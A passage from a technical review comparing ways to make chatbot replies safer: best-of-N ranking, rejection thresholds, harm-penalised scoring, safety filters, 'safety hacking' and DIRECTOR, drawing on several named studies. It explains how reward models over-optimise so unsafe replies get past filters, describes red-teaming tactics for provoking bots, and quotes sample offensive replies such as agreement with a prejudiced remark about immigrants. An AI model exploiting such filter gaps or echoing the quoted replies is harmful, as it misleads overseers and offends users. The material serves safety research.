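Sriraman and Block agree that too large an N leads to reward hacking, and they offer a simpler remedy than the earlier algorithm. The system draws N replies and picks at random from the top N/M, where M is a fixed number. With N = 160 and M = 16, for example, it picks one of the ten highest-scoring replies. No reply can become much more than M times as likely as it was under the generator, however large N is.

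In the example with the blind spot, best-of-256 would send the polite agreement 92 percent of the time. With M = 16 and a very large N, the remedy would hold that to about 16 percent (1 percent out of the top 6.25 percent). This prevents further deterioration, but the rate is still far worse than the generator's own 1 percent. The developer also has to choose M, which is no easier than choosing N. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever a decline at large N isn't a concern. They also note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the more complicated algorithm or needed fewer draws.

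### Letting annotators reject every reply

Neither remedy helps when none of the generator's candidates is acceptable. Pairwise training also gives the reward model no natural minimum score for an acceptable reply. Rho and Lee address this by letting annotators who compare two replies choose either one or reject both.

The rejection option gives the scores a fixed zero point. Write R for a reply's reward minus the threshold at which annotators would rather have no reply. The chance that an annotator chooses reply i from J replies is then

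exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J)),

and the 1 in the denominator belongs to the rejection option. If two replies have R = 1 and R = −1, the annotator chooses the first 67 percent of the time, the second 9 percent of the time and neither 24 percent of the time. A positive R means that people would choose the reply over nothing more often than not. Because R is measured against a threshold for that particular prompt, annotators can be stricter about a factual question than about a request for a poem.

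Viola's inline training and Amazon's experiments both left out turns without a good candidate reply. A ranker could learn from such turns when not to reply.

Rho and Lee warn against resampling the data to even out the numbers of rejections and choices, because changing their proportion shifts the scores. If a team keeps every rejection but only half of the other examples, every R falls by log 2, or about 0.69. A reply that should score 0.5 then scores −0.19 and counts as unacceptable.

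Because R has a zero point, the system can draw N replies and send the one with the highest estimated R if that estimate is above zero. On a hard prompt, where nearly every reply is unacceptable, this policy becomes less reliable as N grows. If each unacceptable reply has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly scoring above zero, the chance that at least one of 32 does so is 1 − 0.95³², or 81 percent.

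Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold along with N. They collect the scores of replies to hard prompts and define G(t) as the share of these scores at or below t. The threshold t_N for N draws is the value that satisfies

G(t_N)^N = G(0),

or zero if that value is negative. If 95 percent of the scores on hard prompts are below zero, the threshold for 16 draws is the level that only 0.32 percent of them exceed. The chance that the best of the 16 gets through is then 5 percent, the same as for a single draw with a threshold of zero.

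The full method, best of mini-N in-loop, draws replies in small batches. After each batch, the system compares the best score so far with the threshold for the number of replies drawn. It sends the best reply if its score meets the threshold and otherwise draws another batch. When the budget runs out, the system can decline to answer or hand the conversation to a person. A developer who cares more about speed can keep the threshold at zero, so the system stops at the first reply it scores as acceptable.

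The experiment tested this on film reviews. A small language model with 270 million parameters continued the openings of reviews, and a continuation counted as acceptable if its sentiment was positive. A sentiment classifier with added random noise replaced the annotators, and Rho and Lee trained the reward model on 10,000 of its choices.

| Method, with a budget of 32 draws | Unacceptable replies accepted | Share of unacceptable best replies accepted (%) | Share of acceptable best replies accepted (%) |
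|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, threshold zero | 210 | 54.1 | 95.4 |
| Two batches of 16, raised thresholds | 63 | 15.8 | 65.7 |
| Two batches of 16, threshold zero | 225 | 54.0 | 95.4 |

Raising the thresholds reduced false acceptances by 70 percent. The fast version accepted slightly more bad replies than best-of-32 but averaged 6.16 seconds instead of 7.98.

With the raised thresholds, the system rejected 884 replies, 548 of which were acceptable. Rho and Lee give the test set as 1,000 prompts, but their counts for each method add up to 2,000, so the system rejected 44 percent of the cases they counted. A socialbot that used its fallback reply that often would be very dull.

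False acceptances with ordinary best-of-N roughly doubled, from 104 to 210, as N rose from 1 to 32. The average true quality of the chosen replies improved over the same range, but a positive score became a less reliable sign that a reply was acceptable. An ordinary best-of-32 system has no threshold, so it would have sent those 210 replies and another 177 unacceptable ones that scored below zero.

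The way hard prompts are chosen is a weak point when the aim is to prevent harm. Rho and Lee draw 150 replies to each candidate prompt and classify the prompt as hard if the reward model accepts so few that its true acceptance rate is very probably below 5 percent. A reward model that scores polite prejudice as good conversation would accept most of the replies to the remark about immigrants, so that prompt would count as easy and have no influence on the thresholds. The method therefore protects against random scoring errors much better than against consistent ones.

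### Subtracting a weighted harm score

A single score for overall quality can also hide a trade between helpfulness and harm, because a reply can compensate for some harm by being very helpful. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use two models instead. One gives each reply a helpfulness score r, and the other gives it a harm score c, which is higher for more harmful replies. The system sends the reply with the highest value of

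r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y),

where λ is a weight of zero or more. An invented set of scores shows why the size of λ matters.

| Reply to the remark about immigrants | r | c | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.6 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, polite agreement | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 | −1 |
| D, mild disagreement | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| C, deflection to films | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2.2 | 5 |

The system agrees with the prejudice when there is no penalty, disagrees when the penalty is moderate, and changes the subject when it is heavy. Developers often set the penalty's weight, λ, by hand. In Lagrangian reward augmentation, they instead choose the highest average harm score they will tolerate and calculate the smallest λ that keeps the system at or below that limit.

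The calculation begins with an idealised system that sends each reply with a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x)·exp[(r − λc)/β], where β controls how far the system can move from its generator. Chittepu and colleagues prove that this system's average harm score never rises as λ increases, so the right λ can be found by binary search, which tries a value, checks whether the average is over budget, and halves the remaining range.

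The average was estimated from 20 replies to each of 2,000 prompts. The calculation was repeated on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, and λ was set to the 97.5th percentile of the results in case real users differed from the sample. This took about two minutes. A system in use should draw at least as many replies per prompt as the calibration did, because with fewer the weight will be too severe.

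The main experiments used two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, which the researchers first trained to follow instructions. They trained the helpfulness and harm models on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people judged the two qualities separately, and used best-of-20 to pick the replies. For Llama, they tried several budgets.

| Budget for the average harm score | Calculated λ | Measured average harm score |
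|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None exists | – |

The system met every achievable budget. The last two rows show the limit of any ranking method. Lowering the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 increased the weight tenfold, and at −5.00 no weight was sufficient because the generator's replies weren't harmless enough. Developers can at least use a calibration like this to find the problem before users encounter it.

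Chittepu and colleagues then compared best-of-20 with two ways of training the language model itself. Safe-RLHF uses reinforcement learning under a similar harm budget, and SafeDPO trains directly on preference pairs. Separate helpfulness and harm models scored Llama's replies to 1,024 test prompts. Safe-RLHF had the best overall balance of helpfulness and safety. With the calibrated λ of 0.6, best-of-20 was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. With λ = 0 its replies were very harmful, and with λ = 2 it lost helpfulness for little gain in safety. Methods that applied the combined score word by word during generation were less helpful than the model without any safety method.

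A second evaluation, in which GPT-4o-mini rated the same systems from 1 to 10, was less encouraging. Best-of-20 did about as well as SafeDPO, but its ratings barely changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised judges. That explanation is plausible, but the specialised judges come from the same research group as the Safe-RLHF code the experiments were built on, so their scores may reflect the same assumptions about harm as the models that did the ranking. Human ratings would have been a better test.

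The budget also applies only to the average. If 99 replies each have a harm score of −5 and one has a score of 90, the average is −4.05, which meets a budget of −4.00. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on the average can miss rare but severe failures. The penalty depends on the accuracy of the harm model. If that model mistakenly gives candidate A a low harm score, a larger λ makes the system more likely to choose it.

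This ranker has no minimum score for a reply, unlike one trained with a rejection option. If every candidate is harmful, the system still sends one of them, whatever the value of λ.

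## Ranking compared with filtering, and the two combined

A filter computes a safety score g for each reply and keeps the reply only if g(x, y) ≥ b, where b is a threshold the developers chose beforehand. If no reply meets the threshold, the system has nothing to say, which never happens with a plain ranker. The filter's decision on candidate A, the polite agreement that immigrants are lazy, does not depend on the other replies in the pool. A ranker, however, can choose A simply because a better reply arrived too late to be ranked.

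A filter applies the same threshold to conversations about football, medicine and immigration, so its scores must be comparable across all conversations. A ranker's scores only have to put the replies to one user turn in the right order.

### What each one misses

A list of forbidden words misses A. A classifier that scores each reply without the conversation might catch A, because "Some people were just never taught to work" is faintly insulting on its own. It would almost certainly miss candidate G, "My wife and I were saying the same thing over dinner," which is offensive only because of the remark it agrees with. Viola's ranker took the conversation as input, so it could in principle learn to rank G lower. A filter can use the conversation too, but many older ones did not.

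Replies like A and G are common enough to matter. *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) added a reply from each of two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, to 2,000 Reddit threads. Five paid workers per thread then marked which comments were offensive and which agreed with earlier ones, producing the ToxiChat dataset. Reddit users agreed with 42 percent of the offensive comments they answered but only 13 percent of the safe ones, perhaps because most people who disagree with an offensive comment don't reply. Both models had learned a similar tendency and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

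Workers marked 179 of DialoGPT's replies as offensive. Only six of these (3.35 percent) contained anything from a list of 378 offensive words and phrases, compared with about 40 percent of GPT-3's 389 offensive replies. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, but the model still learned to produce offensive replies without those phrases. Three of Viola's generators were built on DialoGPT, so a word list would have caught few of their offensive replies.

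These rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. Baheti and colleagues chose half of the threads because a classifier had predicted that their last comment was offensive, and took many from forums known for toxicity. Workers also agreed only loosely about the models' replies. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.32 for offensiveness and 0.18 for whether a reply agreed with an earlier comment.

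BlenderBot, which supplied more of Viola's replies than any other model, had the same weakness. When Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, told the large version that women belong in the home, it answered, "They sure do". They also tried blocking listed words as the model generated its replies, but it still produced unsafe replies using words that were not on the lists. When the model continued Reddit conversations, a safety classifier flagged 10.0 percent of its replies without a word list, 9.1 percent with one list and 7.9 percent with another.

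There is only limited evidence that a classifier does much better when it reads the whole conversation, although one would expect it to. In Baheti and colleagues' tests, a classifier that read the full thread had an F1 score of 0.69 at finding offensive comments, and one that read each comment alone scored 0.61. (F1 combines the share of offensive comments found with the share of flagged comments that were offensive.) But the full-thread classifier's lead was larger on the opening comments of threads, where there is no earlier conversation to read. Much of its advantage must therefore come from something else, probably that its underlying model had already been trained on Reddit.

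Xu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training one type of classifier on the same data with and without the earlier turns. On conversations in which people tried to provoke a bot, it scored 80.8 with the earlier turns and 78.3 without them. A classifier trained without any such conversations scored about 61, so including them in training helped far more than adding the earlier turns.

### Viola's offensiveness filter

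Amazon supplied every team with a classifier for offensive speech. Cho and colleagues found it too sensitive and often wrong. It flagged "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart" and "justin you", the second of which looks like a speech recognition error. They replaced it with Detoxify because Detoxify was more accurate on their own test set, though they don't give the figures. Detoxify is a freely available package built on BERT and trained on data from a 2018 contest in classifying toxic comments.

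False alarms do more harm in Viola when the classifier checks the user's messages than when it checks candidate replies. Suppose that the classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless sentences. If it is checking a pool with seven harmless candidates, the system occasionally loses one and uses another. If it is checking the user's messages, each false alarm makes the bot say that it is uncomfortable. Over 20 harmless turns, 64 percent of users (1 − 0.95²⁰) would hear this at least once.

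A team with a large pool of candidate replies can filter them with a strict threshold, but should use a lenient one for users' messages. Viola used the same threshold for both, so its developers could not filter its replies more strictly without also accusing more users of saying harmful things.

### Changing the subject when a classifier objects

Xu and colleagues at Facebook built a system that filtered replies without using a separate model to rank candidates. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot wrote one reply per turn, and a classifier checked both the user's message and that reply. If the classifier flagged either, the system discarded the reply and suggested changing the subject to a topic picked at random from 1,087 harmless ones. The conversation then continued with the change of subject in its history.

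This design depends on its classifier, so the researchers put most of their effort into the training data. They began with about 150,000 comments from Wikipedia, 8,000 offensive remarks collected for dialogue research, and 16,000 examples that people had written to fool an earlier classifier. Then they paid workers to hold 14-turn conversations with several bots and goad them into saying something unsafe. The workers marked each bot reply during the conversation, and three other people checked the marks. About 40 percent of the utterances in the resulting 5,784 conversations were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots.

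Many workers started by swearing at the bots, which helped little because existing classifiers already caught swearing. When the researchers changed the instructions and suggested open questions about sensitive topics, the workers wrote fewer offensive messages and got more offensive replies from the bots. The remark about immigrants in the invented example is closer to the second approach.

For the safety test, each system replied in 180 provocative conversations kept out of the training data, and three people judged every reply. To measure engagingness, the researchers showed other people one conversation with the filtered system and one with plain BlenderBot, and asked which partner they would prefer for a long conversation. They also counted how often each system changed the subject in ordinary conversations with people.

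| System | Acceptable replies when provoked (%) | People who preferred it to plain BlenderBot (%) | Changes of subject in normal chat (% of replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0 | – | – |
| With an earlier safety classifier | 78.2 | 55 | 4.9 |
| With a new classifier, existing data only | 87.2 | 45 | 2.6 |
| With a new classifier, provoked conversations added | 94.4 | 47 | 0.3 |
| With a classifier for sensitive topics | 73.3 | 37 | 8.0 |
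| With the last two classifiers together | 96.6 | 51 | 4.8 |

The classifier trained on provoked conversations cut unacceptable replies from 45 percent to under 6 percent and interfered with about one ordinary reply in 300. Only the topic classifier, when used on its own, made the bot significantly less engaging. It kept the bot away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex. This is strong evidence that a filter can remove most offensive replies from a chatbot without making it dull.

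The smaller differences are less certain. With 180 conversations, an acceptable rate of 94.4 percent means ten replies were unacceptable, and the true rate could be from about 90 to 97 percent. Adding the topic classifier reduced the number of unacceptable replies by four. The last column is noisy as well, since a system with two classifiers should not change the subject less often than a system with only one of them.

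The test conversations came from the same exercise as the training data, so a user with new tricks would probably be better than the workers at provoking offensive replies. The test also measured whether a reply was offensive, which a change of subject almost never is. When a user talked about stealing things in the park, the filtered bot proposed to talk about Cheetos. This was an improvement on plain BlenderBot, which replied that it sounded like fun. Xu and colleagues did not study replies to users who mention self-harm, for whom a change of subject would be far worse.

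### LaMDA: remove the unsafe, then rank the rest

A system with several candidates can use another reply when the filter rejects one. Google's LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters, worked this way. *LaMDA* (2022) describes using one model to both write and score the replies. To score a candidate, the system added the name of a quality, such as "unsafe" or "interesting", after it and read the probability the model gave to each possible rating. The model had already processed the conversation and the reply, so each score required only a few extra tokens, whereas Xu and colleagues had to load and run a separate classifier.

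The system dropped every candidate whose predicted safety was below a threshold. It ranked the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the model's estimate that crowdworkers would give the reply that label. A reply is specific if it would not fit just any conversation. Sensibleness on its own would have favoured dull answers: a bot that says "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement scores 70 percent on it.

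Unlike Viola's annotators, Google's crowdworkers judged safety separately from quality. They held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, some ordinary, some on sensitive topics and some meant to make the model break its rules. Three other workers checked each reply against a list of safety objectives, including avoiding harmful suggestions and unfair bias. A reply counted as safe only if, for every objective, at least two of the three said the reply met it.

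A weighted sum can let a reply make up for low safety by being interesting, but a threshold removes any reply that falls below it, however interesting. The ranking formula has no term for safety, though, so a reply that barely passes the filter is not penalized against one that is clearly safe. Suppose candidate A, which agrees that immigrants are lazy, passes. With invented probabilities of 0.95 for sensible, 0.90 for specific and 0.50 for interesting, it scores 4.25. Candidate D, the mild disagreement, might get 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40, for a score of 4.10. Candidate C, the deflection to films, might get 0.90, 0.20 and 0.30, for 3.20. The system would then select candidate A.

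Google tested the LaMDA models on 1,458 turns from conversations designed to provoke them. Increasing model size alone did little to improve safety. Safety training made the models significantly safer at every size, and among the models with this training, larger ones were safer. Even the best model's replies were still much less safe than those crowdworkers wrote themselves. The ranking also worked, and LaMDA's replies were sensible 92.3 percent of the time.

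The published comparison doesn't show how much of the safety gain came from the filter, because the safer version also had a better generator. Google had used the safety and quality scores to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the original training data, then trained the model further on them.

### When the combination helps

How much safety a ranker adds after a filter depends on how it treats the harmful replies the filter missed. The earlier model of selection weights can illustrate this. In this example, the pool has seven candidates, three of them harmful, and each acceptable reply has a weight of 1. The filter has a 90 percent chance of catching each harmful reply, independently of the others, and never removes an acceptable one.

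| How the system chooses | Risk of a harmful reply (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 42.9 |
| Ranker that gives harmful replies a weight of 0.1 | 7.0 |
| Filter, then at random | 5.8 |
| Filter, then the same ranker | 0.7 |
| Filter, then a ranker that gives the missed replies a weight of 3 | 12.1 |

If the ranker also gives low scores to the harmful replies that get past the filter, the two together reduce the risk about sixtyfold. But if the ranker ranks those replies above acceptable ones, picking at random from the replies that pass the filter would be safer.

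A filter and a ranker can plausibly fail on the same replies, because a filter is most likely to miss harm that is polite and fluent, and a ranker trained on conversation quality tends to favour such replies. Both components reject offensive replies that are also clumsy, so testing each one on typical offensive replies can make the pair look safer than it is.

### Safety hacking

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, worked out what happens to this bad case as the pool grows. By safety hacking they mean choosing a reply that passes the learned safety filter but is in truth unsafe. No one need intend it. The procedure they analyse is the one LaMDA used, with a reward model as the ranker:

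1. Draw N replies to the same prompt from one language model.
2. Score each for safety with a filter and discard those below the threshold.
3. Send the remaining reply with the highest reward, or a fallback if none remains.

The filter misses a few unsafe replies. The reward model then scores the remaining replies, and the one with the highest reward is selected. If unsafe replies are over-represented among the very highest rewards, increasing N, the number of candidates, makes it more likely that an unsafe reply is selected.

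In the simplest case, some unsafe replies pass the filter and get a higher reward than any safe reply can. Call the chance that a single draw is one of these u. The system then sends an unsafe reply whenever at least one such reply turns up, so

P(unsafe reply) ≥ 1 − (1 − u)^N.

With u at 1 percent, the least possible risk is as follows.

| Draws (N) | Unsafe reply at least (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
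| 7 | 6.8 |
| 16 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 63.4 |
| 500 | 99.3 |

This is over-optimisation, and a filter that is accurate on average does not prevent it. In this case, a filter that is wrong about one reply in a hundred fails in most conversations once the system draws a hundred replies. Wachi and colleagues prove that even if the average errors of both the filter and the reward model are arbitrarily small, a large enough N makes an unsafe choice nearly certain. But N may need to be very large. If u is one in 10,000, it takes about 7,000 draws to reach an even chance of an unsafe choice, and with seven draws the risk is only 0.07 percent.

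Usually some safe replies score highly as well. Pick any reward level t. Let s be the chance that a draw is a safe reply that passes the filter and scores above t, and let u now be the same chance for an unsafe one. Then

(1 − s)^N − (1 − s − u)^N ≤ P(unsafe reply) ≤ 1 − (1 − u)^N + (1 − s − u)^N.

The left side is the chance that at least one unsafe reply and no safe one scores above t, in which case an unsafe reply must be ranked first. The right side is one minus the chance that at least one safe reply and no unsafe one scores above t. If 5 percent of draws are safe replies above t and only 0.01 percent are unsafe ones, the risk with a hundred draws is at most 1.6 percent. The risk therefore depends on which kind of reply is more common at the top of the reward scale, which a developer can estimate from labelled samples.

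In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, drawing more candidates also made the system safer or more dangerous depending only on the reward model's errors. Of the replies drawn, 39 percent were safe and passed the filter, 1 percent were unsafe and passed, and 60 percent were correctly rejected. The safe replies had a true value of 0.8 and the unsafe ones that passed had 0.2, but the reward model's random errors were five times as large for the unsafe ones, so it occasionally overrated one enormously. The unsafe share of replies sent rose from 2.3 percent with one draw to 99.96 percent with 8,192. When the researchers made the errors equally small for both kinds, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 draws.

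The theory assumes that the draws are independent and come from one generator, as in best-of-N. Viola chose from a pool of about seven candidates, which came from several generators with different tendencies. If the draws are still independent given the conversation, mixing generators changes the risk little. Seven generators that each produce a winning unsafe reply 1 percent of the time give a risk of 6.8 percent. If one generator does so 7 percent of the time and the other six never do, the risk is 7 percent. Safety hacking adds modestly to the risk for a system with a pool as small as Viola's, and matters more to developers who draw hundreds of replies to improve quality. Wachi and colleagues don't cover systems that use the scores to steer further generation. They suspect that these systems could make the problem worse but have no result for them.

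### Tests with current filters

Wachi and colleagues then tried the procedure on real models. They took 714 harmful requests from three public collections and drew 256 replies to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. The main filter was Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta that classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. They kept a reply if Llama Guard gave it at least a 95 percent chance of being safe, and used a reward model called Beaver to choose among the replies that passed. They then used another classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, to determine which of the chosen replies were actually unsafe.

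The system can select an unsafe reply either because the filter left no safe reply in the pool or because the reward model scored an unsafe reply above the safe ones. The researchers counted these separately, as percentages of the cases in which at least one reply passed the filter. They repeated the test with another reward model, Skywork, and with a smaller filter from Google, ShieldGemma.

| Filter | Reward model | Draws (N) | No safe reply left (%) | Unsafe reply beat a safe one (%) | All unsafe choices (%) |
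|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Either | 1 | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 256 | 1.6 | 11.7 | 13.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 256 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 1 | 12.1 | 0 | 12.1 |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 256 | 1.0 | 13.8 | 14.8 |

Drawing more replies meant that the system was seldom left with only unsafe ones, as advocates of the method hope. It also cut the share of requests for which no reply passed the ShieldGemma filter, from 14.2 percent to 1.3 percent. But when ShieldGemma passed both safe and unsafe replies, Beaver, used as the ranker, ranked an unsafe one first 35 percent of the time, and these failures more than cancelled the gain. The requests were harmful, and a reward model that mainly rewards helpful answers would behave this way, as the one that Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness alone did.

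With the same replies and the same filter, Skywork chose half as many unsafe replies as Beaver. The choice of ranker therefore mattered as much for safety here as the choice between these two filters, even though neither reward model was meant as a safeguard.

The effect is much smaller than the worst case in the theory. Going from one draw to 256 raised the unsafe share by 4.3 percentage points with Llama Guard and 2.7 with ShieldGemma, though the second rise is not much larger than its statistical uncertainty. The absolute rates also depend on the HarmBench classifier, which can make mistakes just as the filters can, so some of the 9.1 percent may be harmless replies that it misjudged. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini also scored the chosen replies for being both safe and useful. With Beaver, its scores fell as N rose, so at least the direction of the effect does not depend on a single judge.

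The 9.1 percent also shows how much a current filter can let through on hostile prompts before any ranking takes place. Such a filter also takes a lot of compute. Llama Guard 3 has more parameters than the model whose replies it checked, and it had to process all 256 replies. By contrast, Xu and colleagues' largest classifier was less than a quarter of the size of their chatbot.

### Limiting the ranker's influence

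The proposed remedy, constrained pessimistic sampling, keeps the filter but no longer always sends the top reply. It first cuts off extreme rewards at fixed limits. Then it gives each reply that passed the filter a weight of

w = max(0, (r − λ)/β),

where r is the reward and β is a number that the developer sets. The system finds the value of λ for which the weights average 1, and picks a reply at random in proportion to its weight.

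Suppose the filter has removed the insult and three other candidates, and the remaining four have rewards of 0 for the octopus fact, 1 for the deflection, 2 for the mild disagreement and 4 for the polite agreement. With β = 1, λ is 1 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The system sends the polite agreement 75 percent of the time, whereas ordinary best-of-N would always send it. With β = 4, the probability falls to 39 percent, and as β grows it approaches 25 percent, the same as choosing at random.

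The benefit is a limit on the risk that holds for any N. If κ is the unsafe share of the replies that pass the filter, and R is the distance between the two cut-off points for rewards, then

P(unsafe reply) ≤ κ + √[(R/β)·κ(1 − κ)].

In the simulation κ was 2.5 percent, R was 4 and β was 1, which guaranteed that no more than 34 percent of replies would be unsafe. That guarantee alone would give a developer little reassurance, but the actual share of unsafe replies stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 percent however many replies the method drew.

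The method also doesn't identify which of the remaining replies are unsafe, so it limits a good ranker as much as a bad one. With Skywork and 256 draws, it sent unsafe replies 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for taking the top reply. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always the safer choice. It guards against the possibility that the reward model favours unsafe replies, so a developer who has checked that the model favours safe ones is better off without it.

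Improving the filters and rankers themselves addresses the problem more directly. A ranker behind a filter has to detect the harmful replies that the filter missed, and Viola's labels probably included only a few of those. A team could get many more by collecting conversations in which people try to provoke harmful replies, as Xu and colleagues did, then running the candidate replies through its own filter and asking people to label the ones that pass.

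## Ranking compared with changing the generator

Labelling the harmful replies that get past a filter can improve the ranker, but not the pool of candidate replies it chooses from. Suppose a generator gives an acceptable reply to some hostile remark in 1 percent of draws. A system would need about 230 draws for a 90 percent chance of getting at least one acceptable reply, and its ranker would still have to pick that reply out. If the developers retrain the generator so that half of its replies to that remark are acceptable, four draws are enough to reach the same chance.

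In the earlier example with hard contexts, all seven candidates were harmful on 0.48 percent of turns. If retraining lowered the chance of a harmful candidate in those contexts from 0.9 to 0.5, that figure would fall about sixtyfold, to 0.01 × 0.5⁷, or 0.008 percent.

Ranking has practical advantages, though. It works with generators that a team cannot retrain, such as Amazon's services in Viola, and the team can update the ranker separately. Viola's developers replaced the ranker for most of their users twice during the competition without having to change a generator.

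A ranker can also learn from bad replies. Ordinary language-model training raises the probability of every sentence in the training data, so developers can only use sentences they want the model to imitate. The candidates that Viola's annotators marked "bad" were unsuitable for this kind of training, but they could serve as distractors for the ranker.

### DIRECTOR's second output

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) changes the generator so that it can also learn from bad examples. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, the network turns the text so far into a vector, and an output layer called a head converts this vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. DIRECTOR adds a second head that estimates, for every possible next token, the probability that the text is still safe once that token is added. The two heads share the rest of the network.

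The model then chooses the next token x with probability

P(x) = P_LM(x) · P_safe(x)^γ / Z,

where P_LM comes from the ordinary head, P_safe comes from the new one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With γ = 1, this is Bayes' rule for the next token given that the text is safe. With γ = 0, the second head has no effect. Arora and colleagues used γ = 5 in their safety tests, which greatly exaggerates the second head's estimates.

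Suppose a user writes "immigrants are just lazy, you think so too, right". For the first word of the reply, the ordinary head gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "I'm" (as in "I'm not sure that's fair") a probability of 0.1, while the second head gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With γ = 5, "Yes" gets 0.6 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.019 and "I'm" gets 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.059, so the model is about three times as likely to start with "I'm" as with "Yes". A ranker can only choose among complete replies, and every candidate may begin with "Yes".

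Training alternates between ordinary text, which trains the first head, and text labelled safe or unsafe, which trains the second. Each labelled token trains only the second head's output for that token. An optional step called label normalisation pushes the other outputs towards 0.5, so that the head doesn't rate tokens it has no labels for as strongly safe or unsafe.

The example with "Yes" works only if the second head has learned that agreement is harmful after this particular remark. It had little opportunity to learn this, because most of the safety examples were single remarks without a conversation, and the researchers used each remark as both the context and the reply. Such examples can teach a model to avoid insults, but not to recognise candidate G, the dinner-table agreement, which is offensive only as an answer to something else.

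### The test on toxic prompts

Arora and colleagues started with a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot trained on Reddit and had it reply to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. The unmodified model often gave toxic replies, sometimes repeating the same swear words. They compared DIRECTOR with a 300-million-parameter ranker trained on the same safety labels, and with FUDGE and PACER, which use a separate classifier to rescore the ten most likely tokens at every step. PACER also ranks the finished replies.

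A classifier judged whether each reply was safe. To check that the models could still hold an ordinary conversation, the researchers measured word overlap between the models' replies and human replies in ConvAI2, the dataset of friendly conversations that Viola's team also used.

| System | Replies classed as safe (%) | Overlap with human replies (F1) | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 60.7 | 0.159 | 0.228 |
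| Ranker | 74.6 | 0.153 | 0.247 |
| FUDGE | 62.8 | 0.154 | 1.988 |
| PACER | 73.1 | 0.155 | 3.726 |
| DIRECTOR, rest of the network frozen | 77.5 | 0.157 | 0.523 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3 | 0.156 | 0.316 |
| DIRECTOR with label normalisation | 93.3 | 0.158 | 0.286 |

The ranker removed about a third of the unsafe replies and DIRECTOR about three quarters, with almost no change in overlap. DIRECTOR was somewhat slower than the ranker but far faster than FUDGE or PACER. The small differences in speed are hard to interpret because the frozen version has the same structure as the full one but took much longer.

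Most of DIRECTOR's lead over the ranker came from retraining the whole network. When the researchers froze the generator and trained only the second head, 77.5 percent of replies were safe, barely more than with the ranker. A team that cannot retrain its generator would therefore miss most of DIRECTOR's advantage over ranking.

DIRECTOR was still safer than ranking when the generator was larger. With three billion parameters, the unmodified model was safe 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.6 percent with a ranker and 86.2 percent for DIRECTOR. The ranker came closer to DIRECTOR in preventing contradictions, raising the share of consistent replies from 77.0 to 87.0 percent, compared with 92.1 percent for DIRECTOR.

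People also judged replies to 150 of the toxic prompts. They considered 107 of DIRECTOR's replies safe (71 percent), compared with 54 of the unmodified model's (36 percent). Both figures are well below the classifier's, so the classifier probably passed many replies that people would call unsafe. People didn't judge the ranker's replies, so only the classifier's scores show DIRECTOR's lead over the ranker.

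Safe replies can also be poor. Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, trained a larger model, OPT-6.7B, with DIRECTOR and tested it on about 1,000 remarks designed to provoke unsafe replies. DIRECTOR raised the share of safe replies from 57.8 to 79.8 percent, the best result among the methods they compared. But the share of replies that a separate model classified as a good fit for the remark fell from 88 to 72 percent. DIRECTOR replied "Your opinion is quite wrong" to a claim that Chinese people cheat. The overlap measure on ConvAI2 could not have revealed this problem because it covers only friendly conversations.

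Meade and colleagues also tried changing the generator's behaviour without training it. For each remark, they found ten similar conversations with good replies and put them in the prompt as examples. Of the resulting replies, 77.6 percent were safe. GPT-3.5-Turbo, used as a judge, picked them in 69 percent of comparisons with the other methods, compared with 43 percent for DIRECTOR's replies. An automated judge's choices are weak evidence of quality, and the study did not include a ranker, but the results suggest that a team that controls the prompt can make good replies more likely even if it cannot retrain the model.

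### Why ranking did so much better in the red-teaming study

Ganguli and colleagues found in their red-teaming study that the system that ranked candidate replies was the hardest to provoke at every model size. A ranker achieved far less in the DIRECTOR experiment, most likely because of the pool of candidates it had to choose from.

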